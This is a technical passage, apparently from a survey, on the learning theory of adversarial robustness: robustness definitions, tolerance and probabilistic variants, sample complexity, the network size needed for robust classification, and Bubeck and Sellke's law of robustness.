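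The lower bound also holds for any class that contains the monotone conjunctions, such as linear classifiers on bits. Under the usual definition, on the order of d/ε examples are enough for linear classifiers. With d = 1,000 and r = 30, the exact definition requires on the order of a billion examples.

Learning is feasible when the attacker's budget is small and the distribution is smooth. Gourdeau considers log-Lipschitz distributions, in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor. If r is at most of order log d, a number of examples polynomial in d is enough to learn monotone conjunctions. The same holds for decision lists, which are sequences of if-then rules, if each condition involves at most a fixed number of bits. For conjunctions on uniform strings, this is because a short conjunction gives the learner enough examples labelled plus to identify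 its bits, while the attacker can rarely make a string satisfy a long one. For example, a random string has about 30 zeros among the bits of a 60-bit conjunction, and an attacker with 10 flips cannot remove them all.

The learner might also ask questions about points near its training examples. Asking for their true labels doesn't remove the exponential sample complexity for conjunctions, even under the uniform distribution. A stronger query asks whether the classifier agrees with c everywhere within some radius of a training example, and returns a counterexample if it doesn't. Gourdeau proved that if this radius is smaller than the attacker's, learning for every distribution remains impossible for many classes. If the two radii are equal, a version of RERM succeeds.

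In the example with six inputs, the radius affects whether a query can find the learner's mistake. Suppose the true label changes at 2.4 and the learner proposes t = 3.5. A query of radius 0.3 around the input 2 covers only the points from 1.7 to 2.3, where the learner is right. A query of radius 1 reaches up to 3 and can return 2.9, whose true label is plus. Each counterexample narrows the range of possible thresholds, but the learner may never find 2.4 exactly, and for linear classifiers on real numbers the number of queries has no upper limit. Gourdeau therefore also considers attackers of limited precision, for whom a counterexample counts only if the classifier is wrong at every point within a small distance of it. If that distance is 0.01, a learner that always proposes the midpoint of the remaining range needs at most six counterexamples.

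### When the true label changes inside the ball

The usual definition can require wrong answers. If the true label changes at 2.4, a robust classifier at r = 1 must answer minus at 2.7. Gourdeau illustrates this by contrasting handwritten digits, where a few strokes can turn a three into an eight, with photographs of boats and dogs, which are far apart. As the radius grows, the best classifier under the usual definition eventually becomes a constant function, while under the exact definition it is c at every radius.

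*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* found that the classes in common image data sets are well separated. But this separation is a distance between inputs that occur in the data, and it doesn't determine where the true label changes between them. In the example, the separation is 3 whether the label changes at 2.4 or at 3.2.

A change nobody can see will hardly ever alter the label a person would give, so the two definitions largely agree for invisible perturbations. For larger changes, one can choose neighbourhoods that fit the true labels. If the label changes at 2.4, the input 2 could have a radius just under 0.4 and the input 5 a radius of 2.6. Under the 2026 bounds, such irregular neighbourhoods do not increase the worst-case sample complexity, but someone has to specify them in advance. Ashtiani and colleagues consider this a major drawback of the framework, because a learner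 cannot realistically know the right perturbations. They point to work on robustness that adapts to the distribution and on learners that handle many kinds of perturbation at once.

The choice of definition also depends on the guarantee one wants. According to Gourdeau, the usual definition guarantees a certain stability, perhaps with some loss of accuracy, while the exact definition guarantees agreement with the truth.

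### Tolerance for an uncertain radius

Even where small changes are harmless, nobody knows exactly how small they have to be. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, argue that it makes little sense to come arbitrarily close to a target that was "picked somewhat arbitrarily to begin with". They judge the learner at radius r but compare it with the best classifier at a slightly larger radius:

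rob(f) at radius r ≤ lowest rob in the class at radius (1 + γ)r, plus ε

Setting the tolerance γ to 0 gives the usual problem. For the six inputs at r = 1.4, thresholds between 3.4 and 3.6 are robust. With γ = 5%, the comparison radius is 1.47 and some thresholds are still robust, so the learner's robust error at 1.4 must be at most ε. With γ = 10%, the comparison radius is 1.54, which is more than half the separation, and even the best threshold fails on one input in six. A learner with a robust error of 17% at radius 1.4 then meets the standard, even though some thresholds have zero robust error at that radius.

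Tolerance helps because it lets the learner smooth away small flaws. Suppose we enlarge the class, and RERM returns a classifier with threshold 3.5 that also wrongly answers plus between 0.49 and 0.51. This can happen if neither 0 nor 1 was in the training data. At r = 1 the flaw lies in the neighbourhoods of both 0 and 1, so both count as errors. If we replace the answer at each point with the majority answer within distance 0.1, the flaw disappears, because it fills at most a tenth of any such interval, and the threshold stays at 3.5.

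Ashtiani and colleagues proved in 2025 that this procedure works for every class of finite VC dimension. The learner runs RERM once at radius (1 + γ)r and then takes the majority answer over a ball of radius γr around each point. If the smoothed classifier is wrong at some z in U(x), the original one is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. That ball lies inside the larger neighbourhood of x and fills a share (γ/(1 + γ))^d of it. Every error that survives smoothing therefore takes up a minimum share of the larger neighbourhood, and a finite set of test points in each neighbourhood is enough to detect it. The bound for finite neighbourhoods then applies, and the learner needs order

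V · (log V + d · log(1 + 1/γ)) / ε

examples in the realizable setting, leaving out δ and further logarithmic factors. For γ = 0.1 and d = 3072, the term d·log(1 + 1/γ) is about 10,600 with logarithms to base 2.

Earlier methods needed more data or more assumptions. The 2022 paper analysed a technique already common in practice, which trains an ordinary classifier on randomly perturbed inputs and smooths its predictions. The technique's sample bound grows like (1 + 1/γ) to a power of order d, and the technique can fail without tolerance. A second, more complicated learner in the same paper reduced the dependence on d to linear. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) obtained a bound of order V·d/ε², up to logarithms, with a variant of RERM alone, but only for regular classes, roughly those whose members have no isolated flaws. A learner that doesn't smooth needs some such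 condition, because Ashtiani and colleagues proved that there are classes with V = 1 that no proper learner can learn, even with tolerance.

The 2026 bounds improve on all of these, since they contain neither d nor γ and hold at γ = 0. Hanneke and Shaeiri point out that the earlier guarantees relied on the gap between the two radii. Tolerance still has a computational advantage, because the smoothing learner runs RERM once, whereas Montasser showed that some classes require V* runs without tolerance. However, each prediction takes more computation with smoothing, because the learner has to evaluate the classifier at many nearby points.

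### Allowing errors on a small share of the neighbourhood

Instead of smoothing small flaws away, one can decide not to count them. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, choose an allowed share α and count an error at x only if f mislabels more than that share of U(x):

Pr[ the share of z in U(x) with f(z) ≠ y exceeds α ]

The flaw between 0.49 and 0.51 fills 1% of the neighbourhoods of 0 and 1 at r = 1, so it doesn't count if α is 1% or more. A larger α also makes robust classification possible at radii where the usual definition rules it out:

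| Definition | Thresholds without robust errors, r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3 to 4 | none |
| Exact, true label changes at 3.2 | 3 to 4 | only 3.2 |
| Exact, true label changes at 2.4 | only 2.4 | only 2.4 |
| Probabilistic, α = 20% | 2.6 to 4.4 | 3.2 to 3.8 |

In high dimensions, even a tiny α greatly reduces how far the boundary must be from x. Almost all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat surface through its centre, so a flat boundary a small distance from x cuts off only a small share of the ball. To keep that share below α, the boundary must be only about q·r/√d from x, where q is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For α = 1% and d = 3072, this distance is 4.2% of r.

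In the first section's Gaussian example, with a standard error of 1% and an ℓ2 radius of 0.4, the usual robust error is 95%. The probabilistic robust error is only 1.5% at α = 1% and 2.4% at α = one in a million. Robey and colleagues proved more generally for two Gaussian classes that, for any fixed α above zero, the gap between the best probabilistic robust error and the best standard error shrinks like 1/√d, whereas at α = 0 it doesn't vanish.

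Low probabilistic error gives little protection against someone who searches for the worst point. Robey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and measured the percentage of test images each network got right:

| Training method | Unaltered image | At least 99% of the neighbourhood | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
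| Adversarial | 84.4 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| Probabilistic | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

The probabilistic method does best against random perturbations and costs almost no accuracy on unaltered images, but an attacker defeats it nearly every time.

Robey and colleagues also state a proposition about sample complexity. For every α₀ between 0 and ½, there is a class for which the required number of examples is of order

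- log₂(1/α₀)/ε² at α = 0
- 1/ε² at any α from α₀ to 1 − α₀, the same as for ordinary learning.

With α₀ = one in a million, the number jumps by a factor of about 20 as the allowed share α falls to zero. A smaller α₀ gives a larger jump, but each α₀ needs its own class of classifiers. The class is built around about log₂(1/α₀) chosen inputs, and each classifier in it answers plus everywhere except on small patches near some of these inputs. When α = 0, every patch counts, and the class can produce every pattern of errors on the chosen inputs. When α is α₀ or more, the patches are too small to count, so all the classifiers are equally good.

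This jump concerns uniform convergence, not learning. At α = 0 it takes more examples for the training error of every member of the class to be close to its true error. The proof gets the number of examples from the number of error patterns, using a theorem whose lower bound holds for standard error but not for robust error in general. A learner needs no data here, because it can return the classifier with no patches, which always answers plus. No other member has a lower robust error on any distribution.

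Robey and colleagues add that fully robust learning can have infinite sample complexity, citing a 2019 theorem by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro. That theorem covers only proper learners, but improper learners need finitely many examples whenever V is finite.

A positive α does not make proper learning possible in general either. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) proved in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that for every α below 1, there is a class with V = 1 that no proper learner can learn under the probabilistic definition. In their construction, all classifiers are wrong on a shared region that makes up exactly a fraction α of each relevant neighbourhood. Any further flaw, however small, then puts a classifier over the limit, so the earlier argument about isolated flaws applies again.

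The difficulty comes from the sharp cut-off at α. Raman and colleagues showed that ordinary minimisation over the class succeeds for every finite V if the loss rises gradually with the mislabelled share. That share is an average over perturbations. If one applies the same perturbation to all the training inputs, the result is an ordinary sample, to which the ordinary theory applies, and averaging over perturbations cannot make the class richer. A gradual loss also helps when the learner is judged at α but compared with the best classifier at a stricter share α′. The proof places a loss that rises from 0 at α′ to 1 at α between the two sharp counts, and a proper learner then needs order

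V / ((α − α′)² · ε²)

examples, up to logarithms. For α′ = 0 plain RERM achieves a bound of this form, with a factor of 1/α², which is 100 for α = 10% and 10,000 for α = 1%. The 2026 voting learner avoids this factor, because its guarantee covers the full robust error, and the probabilistic robust error is never higher than that, whatever the value of α.

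## How large a network must be to keep its label constant on balls

The learning guarantees so far are of little use if no classifier in the class is robust. For neural networks, whether the class contains a robust classifier depends partly on network size. Approximation theory studies how many parameters a network needs to represent a function, regardless of the training method.

Most results concern ReLU networks. Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The units form layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The width is the number of units in the largest layer, and the p parameters are the weights and constants. The network's output is a continuous function of its input, made of flat pieces, and the sign of the output gives the label. A larger network can have more pieces and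 so a more intricate boundary between the labels.

### Storing a finite training set

Suppose first that the network only has to label n training points correctly, whatever their labels are. Up to logarithmic factors, √n parameters are enough, and fewer cannot work for every set of labels. The lower bound follows from the VC dimension, which is at most of order p² for ReLU networks with p parameters. It must be at least n for the networks to fit every labelling of the points, so p must be at least of order √n. For 50,000 points, √n is only about 224, not counting the parameters that connect the network to its inputs. The labels contain 50,000 bits, so each parameter has to store about 224 bits.

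Robust memorisation also requires the correct label at every point within distance r of each training point. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, bound the number of parameters this takes as a function of the ratio

λ = r / (half the separation of the training points)

When λ is close to 0, the balls are tiny compared with the gaps between classes. At λ = 1, the nearest balls of different classes touch. Only the ratio matters, because rescaling the data changes r and the separation equally. For ℓ2 balls, and leaving out logarithmic factors and an additive d, the following numbers of parameters are enough:

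- √n when λ is at most 1/(5n√d)
- n · d^(1/4) · √λ when λ is between 1/(5n√d) and 1/(5√d)
- n · d² · λ⁴ when λ is larger.

Kim and colleagues also prove that some data sets need at least order

(λ² · min(n, d) + 1) · d + √n · min( 1/√(1 − λ²), √d )

parameters. The table shows both bounds for n = 50,000 and d = 3072, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set and of its images. It includes the additive d but sets all hidden constants and logarithms to 1.

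| Ratio λ | Parameters that are enough | Parameters that some data sets need |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.001 | 15,000 | 3,300 |
| 0.1 | 47 million | 98,000 |
| 0.4 | 12 billion | 1.5 million |
| 0.9 | 310 billion | 7.6 million |

For very small balls, a robust network need be no larger than one that only memorises the data points. The construction projects the data onto about log n dimensions, lays a grid over the result and numbers the cells. If every ball fits inside one cell, all its points receive the same cell number, and the network only has to memorise the label for each number. A ReLU network cannot jump from one cell number to the next, so its numbering is wrong in a thin strip along each cell edge. When the balls are small enough, one can shift the grid so that none of them touches a strip.

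For λ in the middle range, some balls inevitably cross the edges of the grid, so the network handles the points in groups and shifts the grid for each group. A small share of a ball may still receive the wrong label. This share can be made arbitrarily small but is not zero, so the bound here matches the probabilistic definition of robustness better than the usual one.

The gap between the two bounds is very wide for large λ. At λ = 0.4, the true number could be anywhere from 1.5 million to 12 billion. Part of the gap comes from how one counts. Kim and colleagues count every entry of every weight matrix, including the zeros. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, count only non-zero connections and need about n·d of them for any λ below ½, up to logarithmic factors. For the data in the table that is 154 million. Their network has a separate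 block for each plus example, whose output is above ¾ inside the example's ball and below 1/(2n) outside a slightly larger ball. The outputs of all blocks add up to more than ¾ near a plus example and to less than ½ near a minus example, so a threshold between the two values separates them. (The figure n·d also appears as a lower bound in von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, but for classifiers that fit noisy labels while keeping a large average distance from the boundary.)

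### Why large balls need a wide first layer

The first part of the lower bound comes from the width of the first layer. Kim and colleagues consider a data set of d + 1 points, in which the origin is labelled minus and the d standard basis vectors are labelled plus. The separation is 1, so r = λ/2.

If robustness is not required, the first layer needs only one unit, which sums the coordinates to give 0 at the origin and 1 at every plus point. But the flat boundary where the sum equals ½ passes within 0.5/√d of every point. In 3072 dimensions this distance is 0.009, so the classifier is robust only for λ up to 0.018.

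Suppose the first layer has m units, with m smaller than d. The rest of the network receives only m weighted sums of the d coordinates, so any movement that leaves all m sums unchanged also leaves the label unchanged. These movements form a subspace of at least d − m dimensions. If the subspace passes within 2r of a plus point, then some point in the ball around that plus point and some point in the ball around the origin differ by a vector in the subspace. The network gives both points the same label, so it mislabels one of them.

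The subspace must therefore be at least 2r = λ away from every plus point. The squared distances from the d plus points to the subspace sum to at most m, so at least one squared distance is m/d or less. Hence λ² ≤ m/d, and the first layer needs at least λ²d units. In three dimensions with one unit, for example, some plus point lies within 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 of the subspace, so robustness fails for any λ above 0.58. In 3072 dimensions, λ = 0.4 requires at least 492 units. Each unit has 3072 incoming weights, which gives the 1.5 million parameters in the table.

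This width is also sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, when n exceeds d. Projecting the data onto m well-chosen dimensions multiplies the distances between points by about √(m/d) but leaves the radius of each ball at r, so balls of different classes stay apart as long as m is at least about 6λ²d. Kim and colleagues report that *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* had already shown that about log n units per layer are enough when λ is at most 1/√d. In the example, this means λ below 0.018, the same range in which a single flat boundary can be robust.

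All these bounds grow polynomially with n and d, so a network of feasible size can be robust on a whole training set, even if the labels are random.

### Why new data can require an exponentially large network

Low robust error on new data requires correct labels around inputs that are not in the training set. If the classes are separated by more than 2r, the function g from the first section is a smooth robust classifier, with a slope of at most 1/r. Li and colleagues approximate a similar function with a ReLU network, for inputs whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. The number of parameters is roughly

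(half the separation − r)^(−d)

With a separation of 0.3 and r = 0.05, this is 10^d.

A smooth function can still require a large network, because it can change sign in many places. In one dimension, a function with a slope of at most 20 can rise from −1 to 1 over a distance of 0.1, so its signs at ten points spaced 0.1 apart can be chosen independently. In d dimensions there are 10^d such points, and a class of networks that can approximate every such function must be able to produce every pattern of signs on them.

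This doesn't yet show that robustness is what requires a large network, because Li and colleagues also prove that even a network with low standard error must be exponentially large if the classes are separated but their labels are otherwise arbitrary. They therefore construct data on which ordinary classification is as easy as possible, as follows.

1. Lay a grid over the first d − 1 coordinates with K equally spaced values in each. This gives K^(d−1) positions.
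2. Place one input at each position, with its last coordinate either slightly above ½ or slightly below. Choose above or below separately for each position.
3. Label the inputs above ½ plus and those below it minus. A flat boundary at height ½ classifies all of them correctly.
4. Make the vertical offset smaller than r. The neighbourhood of each input then contains the point at the same position with height exactly ½, and a robust classifier must give that point the input's label.
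5. Because step 2 allows any choice at each position, the labels that robustness requires at height ½ can form any pattern. A class with a robust classifier for every pattern therefore has V of at least K^(d−1).

Two inputs of different classes are at different positions, so they are at least 1/K apart. In the ℓ∞ norm, a robust classifier therefore exists for any r below 1/(2K). With K = 10 in two dimensions, its boundary has to pass below the plus inputs and above the minus inputs, so it moves up or down at most nine times. In 61 dimensions with the same K, the boundary has to pass on the correct side of 10⁶⁰ inputs.

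Li and colleagues convert V into a number of parameters by noting that every network with at most M parameters fits inside one network with M layers of M units. This network has about M³ parameters, so its V is at most of order M⁶, up to a logarithmic factor. M must therefore be at least of order K^((d−1)/6). If K = 10, this is 10¹⁰ parameters in 61 dimensions and 10²⁰ in 121, ignoring constants. The flat boundary, which has zero standard error, needs only d + 1 parameters.

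The result still holds if the network is allowed a small robust error. Suppose there are 100 positions and the network may fail at ten of them. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible patterns, and each labelling of the 100 points is within ten errors of about 1.9 × 10¹³ of them. The class must therefore produce at least 6.5 × 10¹⁶ different labellings to come within ten errors of every pattern, which requires V ≥ 15 by Sauer's lemma. In general, Li and colleagues prove that V must be at least a twentieth of the number of positions if the robust error is to stay below 10%. The proof isn't specific to ReLU units and covers any family of models whose V grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters, including networks with sigmoid units.

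The two classes are linearly separable and far apart, but the separating hyperplane passes very close to all the inputs. If it were more than r from every input, it would itself be a robust classifier with d + 1 parameters. The theorem holds even for tiny radii because the vertical offset can be arbitrarily small. It shows that data can have widely separated classes and a simple accurate classifier without having a simple robust one.

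### Robust on the training set only

A much smaller network can have a low standard error and be robust on its training set. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, construct a network that returns the stored labels inside the balls around the training examples and uses an ordinary classifier everywhere else. Storing the balls adds about n·d parameters to those of the ordinary classifier.

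On new data, such a network is about as vulnerable as the ordinary classifier alone, because the neighbourhood of a new input lies mostly outside the stored balls. It therefore has low standard error, almost no robust training error and high robust test error. Adversarial training often produces this combination on images.

Li and Li also prove that adversarial training reaches this state in one simple model. Each input has one patch with a signal and several patches of noise, and the attacker can remove nearly all of the signal. A small convolutional network first learns enough of the signal to classify unaltered inputs. It then memorises the noise of each training example, which helps it classify altered training inputs but not new altered inputs. In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network had a robust accuracy of 100% on the training set. On the test set, it classified 98.5%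 of unaltered inputs correctly but had a robust accuracy of only 17.5%. The simulation is weaker evidence than the theorem because its attacker could remove the whole signal, which prevents any classifier from having a robust accuracy above 50%.

### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. If they lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, with k much smaller than d, the relevant dimension could be k instead of d. For the MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, Li and colleagues cite evidence that about ten dimensions are enough.

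They prove that a robust network on such a surface needs a number of parameters exponential in k·log d rather than d. When half the separation exceeds r by 0.1, and with all hidden constants set to 1, this reduces the bound for the digits from 10⁷⁸⁴ to about 10¹⁶³. The result covers only altered inputs that stay on the surface. An attacker who can change each pixel freely will usually move the input off the surface, so the bound doesn't cover common attacks.

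Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which is of order

(separation × √(d/k))^(−k/2)

and applies to every surface that satisfies a curvature condition. This is exponential in k only if the separation is below √(k/d), or about 0.11 for the digits. But researchers commonly test robustness on these digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, which requires a separation of at least 0.6. The bound is then far below one parameter.

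The proof of the lower bound places many separated points on the surface and labels them arbitrarily. The same number of parameters is therefore necessary at r = 0, so the bound also doesn't show that robustness requires a larger network. Putting the grid construction on a flat k-dimensional cube inside the larger space does give a gap between standard and robust classification. The grid then has K^(k−1) positions, and the number of parameters needed for robustness is exponential in k, while a flat boundary still has zero standard error. Low dimension alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a small network can classify robustly, although other surfaces and labels may be easier.

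### From network size to the number of examples

The 2026 bounds for robust learning, by Montasser and by Hanneke and Shaeiri, grow in proportion to V. For the grid data, a class that contains a robust classifier for every pattern has V of at least K^(d−1), so the guarantee requires a number of examples exponential in d. Half-spaces have V of only d + 1, so a learner can come close to the best half-space with few examples, but for most patterns on a large grid even the best half-space has a robust error of almost 50%.

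Li and colleagues prove a bound on parameters, not on training data. For their construction, however, a bound on data follows in a few lines. Suppose someone chooses the pattern at random and draws the training inputs uniformly from the grid. After n examples, the learner has seen at most n positions. At every other position, robustness requires a label at height ½ that the learner can only guess. Its average robust error is therefore at least

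½ · (1 − n / K^(d−1))

With 10⁶⁰ positions, this is still practically 50% after a trillion examples. The bound applies to every learner, whether or not it uses a neural network, so a larger network doesn't help. Ordinary learning on the same data needs at most order d/ε examples, the usual number for half-spaces. For this family of distributions, robustness provably requires exponentially larger networks and exponentially more examples.

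In general, though, needing a large network doesn't mean needing much data. A learner that knew the pattern in advance might still need an enormous network to represent the robust classifier, but it would need no training examples. V measures how many different patterns the learner must be prepared for, so a large V means that some distribution is hard to learn, but a particular distribution may still be easy.

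Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, connect size and data more directly, but only for standard error. They study two-layer networks that minimise the training loss. For every width w, some distribution has both of these properties:

- A network of width w classifies it perfectly.
- If n is below about V·(1 − 4ε), where V belongs to the networks of width w, some network with the lowest possible training loss still has an error above ε.

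For ReLU networks, this means that order d·w examples can be necessary. This lower bound depends on the network size that the distribution requires, and it holds however wide the trained network is. Order d²w²/ε² examples are always enough if the trained network is wide enough, ignoring logarithms and a factor for how confidently the network of width w classifies the data.

The theorems concern the standard error of networks trained on unaltered inputs, so applying them to robustness is an inference. If they carry over, with w as the width of the smallest robust network, the number of examples needed would be exponential whenever that width is. The lower bound covers only some distributions and some of the networks that minimise the loss, so a learner that chooses among those networks differently could do better.

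The choice of model can change both the network size and the number of training examples needed. Yu and colleagues give an example with N points along a line whose labels alternate between plus and minus. A two-layer ReLU network needs at least N/2 units to fit them. With N = 1,000 and 100 training examples, some ReLU network with minimal training loss classifies at most 70% of the points correctly. If each unit computes a sine function instead, one unit can represent the whole pattern, and 22 examples are enough for perfect accuracy with 95% probability, provided the trained network has at least two units. Similarly, if the heights in the grid construction alternated regularly from one position to the next, a model that could express this rule compactly would not need to store the height at every position.

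### Whether natural images are this hard

The exponential bound is for the worst pattern of labels on a grid that fills the whole space, and the classes of real photographs are unlikely to alternate in this way. Li and colleagues note that extra structure in real data could allow a smaller robust network, and they ask which assumptions would allow one of polynomial size. Still, they conjecture that existing networks have low robust test accuracy because of limited expressive power, not because of the training methods. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* attributes the low accuracy to the training methods, on the grounds that image classes are well separated.

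Neither separation nor the share of space that the inputs occupy can resolve this disagreement. The inputs in the grid construction are also well separated, and they are isolated points that occupy no volume, so a robust classifier may need to be exponentially large even when the data are extremely concentrated. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same photographs at several resolutions. As the resolution rose, the share of image space that each class occupied shrank exponentially. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated like this, so the finding removes one reason to think that robust classification of images is impossible. But adversarial examples became easier to find as the resolution rose, even for networks designed to be robust. The study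 doesn't establish whether the cause lies in the data or in the networks.

What would help is a regular boundary. *Fast approximation and learning of binary classification tasks in o-minimal structures* (2026) bounds the size of a ReLU network that approximates a region with a smooth boundary. To reach an average error of ε, the network needs at most order

ε^(−(d−1)/m)

parameters, where m measures the smoothness of the boundary. For d = 10 and ε = 1%, this is 10¹⁸ when m = 1 but only 100 when m = 9. The hidden constant depends on d and m and may be large. The result also allows rare errors anywhere, which can leave the robust error high. It therefore makes a small robust network for regular data more plausible but doesn't prove that one exists.

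Experiments with networks of different sizes support a weaker claim than the exponential bound. Li and Li trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and varied its width. Robust accuracy on the training set was:

| Width relative to the smallest network | Robust training accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

On MNIST at radius 0.3, adversarial training of a very small network, and of versions up to eight times its size, produced classifiers that gave every digit the same label. Ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. At twelve times the original size, robust training accuracy jumped to 99%. Robustness on these training sets thus took more parameters than ordinary accuracy, as the memorisation bounds suggest. The gap between robust training and test accuracy stayed large at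 first, then narrowed as the networks grew further. This is consistent with the idea that size limits robustness on new data, but the trend would be the same whether the required size were polynomial or exponential.

A more informative experiment holds the network fixed and adds training data. If robust test accuracy rises, the network was already large enough to represent a better classifier, and the limit was the original data or the training method. Even with a large enough network and enough data, finding a robust classifier may take too long. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and a moderate number of examples would identify it, but no efficient algorithm that relies only on averages over the data can find it. Ordinary learning is efficient on the same problems, so neither network size nor sample size explains why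 robust learning is hard on them.

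## Smooth fitting of noisy data: the law of robustness

A network can also keep its label constant on a ball if its output changes slowly as the input moves. The Lipschitz constant L is the maximum rate of this change. The law of robustness is a theorem that gives a lower bound on L, in terms of the number of parameters, for any model that fits noisy training labels.

### From a slowly changing score to a constant label

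Suppose a binary classifier labels x plus when g(x) is positive, where the score g has Lipschitz constant L. The label can't change within distance |g(x)|/L of x, by the same argument as for the distance-based score in the first section. For example, if g(x) = 0.6 and L = 2, the label is constant within distance 0.3 of x. Multiplying g by ten also multiplies L by ten but doesn't change the classifier, so L is only meaningful relative to the size of the scores.

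*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) surveys ways to estimate L and keep it small. The simplest estimate multiplies the layers' constants, because the constant of a composition is at most the product of its parts' constants. For eight layers that each at most double distances, the product is 256. The true constant may be much lower, in which case the guaranteed radius is much smaller than it could be.

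A small Lipschitz constant L is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. For the six inputs on a line from the first section, suppose the score is −1 up to 3.49, rises linearly to 1 at 3.51 and stays there. Its Lipschitz constant is 100, which guarantees a radius of only 0.01, yet the classifier is right on every ball of radius 1. A lower bound on L therefore doesn't by itself rule out robustness.

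### The theorem

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) consider a model f with p parameters, trained on n examples whose labels lie between −1 and 1. The labels are noisy, so the input x doesn't fully determine the label y. The noise level σ² is the average variance of y given x, and no predictor can have a mean squared error below σ² on new data. For example, if 10% of ±1 labels are flipped at random, the best prediction is ±0.8 and σ² is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

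A model can get below σ² on the training set by fitting some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability, every model in the class whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − η satisfies

L ≥ constant × (η/σ) × √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. Inputs have a typical length of about 1 here. Fitting the noise with L of order 1 therefore takes order nd parameters, whereas about n are enough to fit it at all.

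The table gives the bound for the 60,000 MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels each, with the constant, the logarithms and η/σ set to 1. The last column is 1/L, the largest radius that L can guarantee around a training input whose score is 1 or −1.

| Parameters p | L is at least | Guaranteed radius is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 4% of an input's length |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 15% |
| 47 million | 1 | 100% |

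### Why smoothness multiplies the price by d

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian distributions and of uniform distributions on spheres and cubes. On such data, a function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant in high dimensions. The probability that it differs from its average by t or more is at most

2 · e^(−dt²/(2cL²))

where c is a constant of the distribution, equal to 1 for a Gaussian. With d = 784 and L = 2, a deviation of 1 has a probability below 10⁻⁴².

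Suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1.

1. Take one fixed function f with constant L. Its average is at most 0 or at least 0. If it is at most 0, f reaches +1 only on a share of about e^(−d/L²) of the inputs, leaving out constants in the exponent. To fit the data, f needs all of the roughly n/2 inputs labelled +1 to fall in this share, which has a probability of about e^(−nd/L²).
2. Among N such functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N · e^(−nd/L²). Unless log N is at least of order nd/L², a fit is very unlikely.
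3. A model with p parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but rounding the parameters hardly changes the output. If each parameter is rounded to one of 1,000 values, then N = 1000^p and log N is about 7p. So p must be of order nd/L², which rearranges to the theorem.

Without the limit on L, a function matches each coin flip with probability ½, so log N only has to be about 0.7n. The limit raises the log N required per label from 0.7 to about d/L². The two values are similar once L reaches √d, and for larger L the theorem gives no stronger bound than the one without the limit.

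For labels that are only partly random, Bubeck and Sellke first show that if a model fits below the noise level, its outputs must correlate with the noise. The rest of the proof limits how strongly a smooth function's outputs can correlate with the noise. The data may also be a mixture of isoperimetric clusters, such as one for each digit. A smooth function can then have a different average on each cluster, but this doesn't help it fit the noise within a cluster.

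The order nd can't be improved. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump at each training input, with height equal to its label y, which takes n(d + 1) parameters. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are more than 1 apart, so a bump of radius 1 around one input doesn't reach the others, and L is of order 1. With fewer parameters, one can first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions. This brings the points closer together, so the bumps have to be steeper and L rises to √(nd/p).

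### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Images probably don't fill all the dimensions of pixel space, so Bubeck and Sellke use an effective dimension instead of the number of pixels. For MNIST they take a value between 15 and 150, which puts nd between about 1 million and 10 million. They compare this with adversarial training experiments by Madry and colleagues, in which robust test accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. The prediction is somewhat high, but it is closer to these results than the old rule of one parameter per training example.

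"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust model for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. This assumes that the images' effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller than their number of pixels. Robustly trained networks had 10⁸ to 10⁹ parameters in 2021. On this estimate, they were too small, which would explain why nobody had a robust ImageNet model.

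| Data | Dimension | n × d |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all pixels | 784 | 47 million |
| MNIST, effective dimension | 15 to 150 | 0.9 to 9 million |
| ImageNet, all pixels | about 200,000 | 2.8 trillion |
| ImageNet, a hundredth of the pixels | 2,000 | 28 billion |
| ImageNet, measured intrinsic dimension | 40 | 560 million |

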